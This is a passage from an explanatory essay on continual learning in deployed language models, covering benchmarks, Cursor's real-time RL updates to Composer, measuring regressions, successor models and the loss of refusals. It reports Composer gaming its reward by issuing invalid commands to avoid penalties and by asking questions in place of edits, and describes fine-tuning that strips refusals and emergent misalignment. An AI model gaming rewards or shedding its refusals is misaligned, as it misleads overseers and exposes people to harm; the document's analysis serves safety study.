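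The largest of these tests, *Continual Learning Exam*, is also the hardest to interpret. It has 120 tasks from professions such as finance and law, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise each failed attempt once after feedback. An agent that learned nothing but had a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would do about as well, passing about 47% of levels and finishing 25% of tasks. Without a comparison run that wipes the memory between levels, it is impossible to tell how much of the score comes from learning and how much from ability.

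Other tests cover longer and more open-ended work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a test in which agents forecast world events from news released in date order. In the paper's own test, agents work through a sequence of machine learning research projects.

### Weights that change in service

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, while customers use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The software records how users respond to what Composer does and converts the responses into rewards. After collecting billions of tokens of interactions, the training program adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-received behavior more likely. Cursor then runs tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if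 nothing important has become worse. A full cycle takes about five hours.

This is much closer to online learning than ordinary training is, but it still uses very large batches because user feedback is noisy. The speed also keeps the training on-policy or nearly so, since the data comes from the current version or one only hours old. That probably limits forgetting, as it did in the experiments on reinforcement learning. Jackson and colleagues mention no replay of older data, and privacy limits could prevent replay anyway if the company has to delete the conversations.

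To see whether the updates helped, Cursor gave some users the new version of Composer 1.5 and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These metrics measure usefulness on current work, and would not reveal whether the model had lost skill in a programming language that few customers use.

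As a side effect, the training also taught Composer to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid command, so Composer received no penalty. The company fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

In a subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer could still edit code, but users would have seen the same result as if it had lost that ability.

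Frequent updates make slow losses hard to catch. Suppose a model gets 80% right on a test of 1,000 questions. That score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of a tenth of a point is too small to detect. If every update caused a drop of that size and went undetected, the model would lose 10 points after 100 updates, or about three weeks at one update every five hours. Comparing each version with a fixed one from a month or a year earlier, instead of with the version just before it, would reveal the loss.

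*Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) describes another company with this measurement problem. Airbnb's engineers were slow to improve their model because they couldn't quickly tell whether a change had helped or hurt. They made their evaluations more reliable, partly by repeating them, and switched to small model updates that each fix a narrow problem. They also test the whole production system, since a change to the model can cause trouble elsewhere. Averaging nine runs of a test cuts the random variation in the score to a third, but it doesn't measure how the model does on questions the test leaves out.

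Elon Musk said in March 2026 that xAI's model Grok 4.20 would get weekly upgrades, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a news page run by a retailer. These upgrades could change the model's weights or only its instructions or software, so the statement is weak evidence of continual training.

Dorovatas and colleagues recommend updating the weights much less often than Cursor does. Their proposed agent learns quickly by writing to an external memory and only occasionally trains its core model on what it has stored. With fewer updates, the model has fewer chances to forget, and the stored memories can serve as replay data. Asawa instead prefers a model designed from the start to keep learning through its weights. Neither proposal has been demonstrated at full scale yet.

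### What a successor keeps

How much a new version of a model inherits from the old one depends on how the company trains it. A model trained from scratch inherits nothing from the old weights. If training continues from an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the new version starts with the old knowledge but can forget some of it.

Cursor has built successive models from the same starting point. It made Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times more reinforcement learning to the pretrained model used for Composer 1, and this later training used more computation than the pretraining had. Composer 2.5 starts from the same checkpoint as Composer 2, an open model called Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Returning to a shared starting point is a safe way to undo damage from later training, but it also discards everything useful that training added, which the company then has to teach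 again.

In distillation, a company trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Like self-generated replay, these outputs seldom cover rare facts, and a smaller model can also store fewer facts.

A company can also shrink a model without training a new one, either by deleting weights or by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization). If a model had filled the capacity of 3.6 bits per weight estimated by Morris and colleagues, storing each weight in 2 bits would force it to lose some information.

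A replacement model can answer far fewer factual questions correctly than the model it replaces. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers and offered GPT-4.1 instead, which was far cheaper and better at coding. By OpenAI's own scores, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, and GPT-4.1 got about 42%. GPT-4.1 was a different model, so nothing had been overwritten, but a customer who switched got about a third fewer correct answers on questions of this kind.

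A model's score can fall without the model losing knowledge. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. They traced part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to. It may still have been able to do the calculation but stopped doing it.

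Unchanged or higher scores can be misleading too. Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 820. The new version might have kept all 800 and gained 20, or lost 100 and gained 120. The totals show only that it lost at most 180, the number it now gets wrong. A customer whose work depends on one of the lost answers is worse off even if the average score rises. Engineers call each such loss a negative flip, and they can count these only by comparing the two versions question by question.

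Sara Hooker and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers in 2019, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Removing a large share of a network's weights barely changed its overall accuracy, but the new errors were heavily concentrated in a small set of images, many of them unusual. Forgetting through training also affects rare material most. The experiment is old and used networks far smaller than current language models, so the size of the effect may differ in those.

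Some behavior has no good test. Cursor says that it improved Composer 2.5's communication style and judgment of how much effort a task needs, and that existing benchmarks capture these poorly. A benchmark that can't detect an improvement in style also wouldn't detect its loss in the next version.

### Losing refusals

Late in training, developers teach a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, with much less data than they use for pretraining. Further training can weaken these refusals, even unintentionally. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. Mixing refusal examples into the training data, a small-scale form of replay, reduced this loss but did not fully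 prevent it.

The effect can spread well beyond the subject of the new training. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something general about what kind of assistant it was, not just a bad coding habit.

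This makes safety tests necessary after every update, which means several times a day for a model that changes every five hours. The only test that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which measures coding. Learning from user reactions could also train a model to refuse less. A user who is refused help with attacking someone else's computer will probably send a dissatisfied reply, and training will discourage such refusals if the reward counts that reply against the model. Cursor has not reported any such change in Composer. It could prevent one by leaving refused requests out of the reward, as long as this doesn't give the model another way to avoid a penalty, as discarding the broken commands did.
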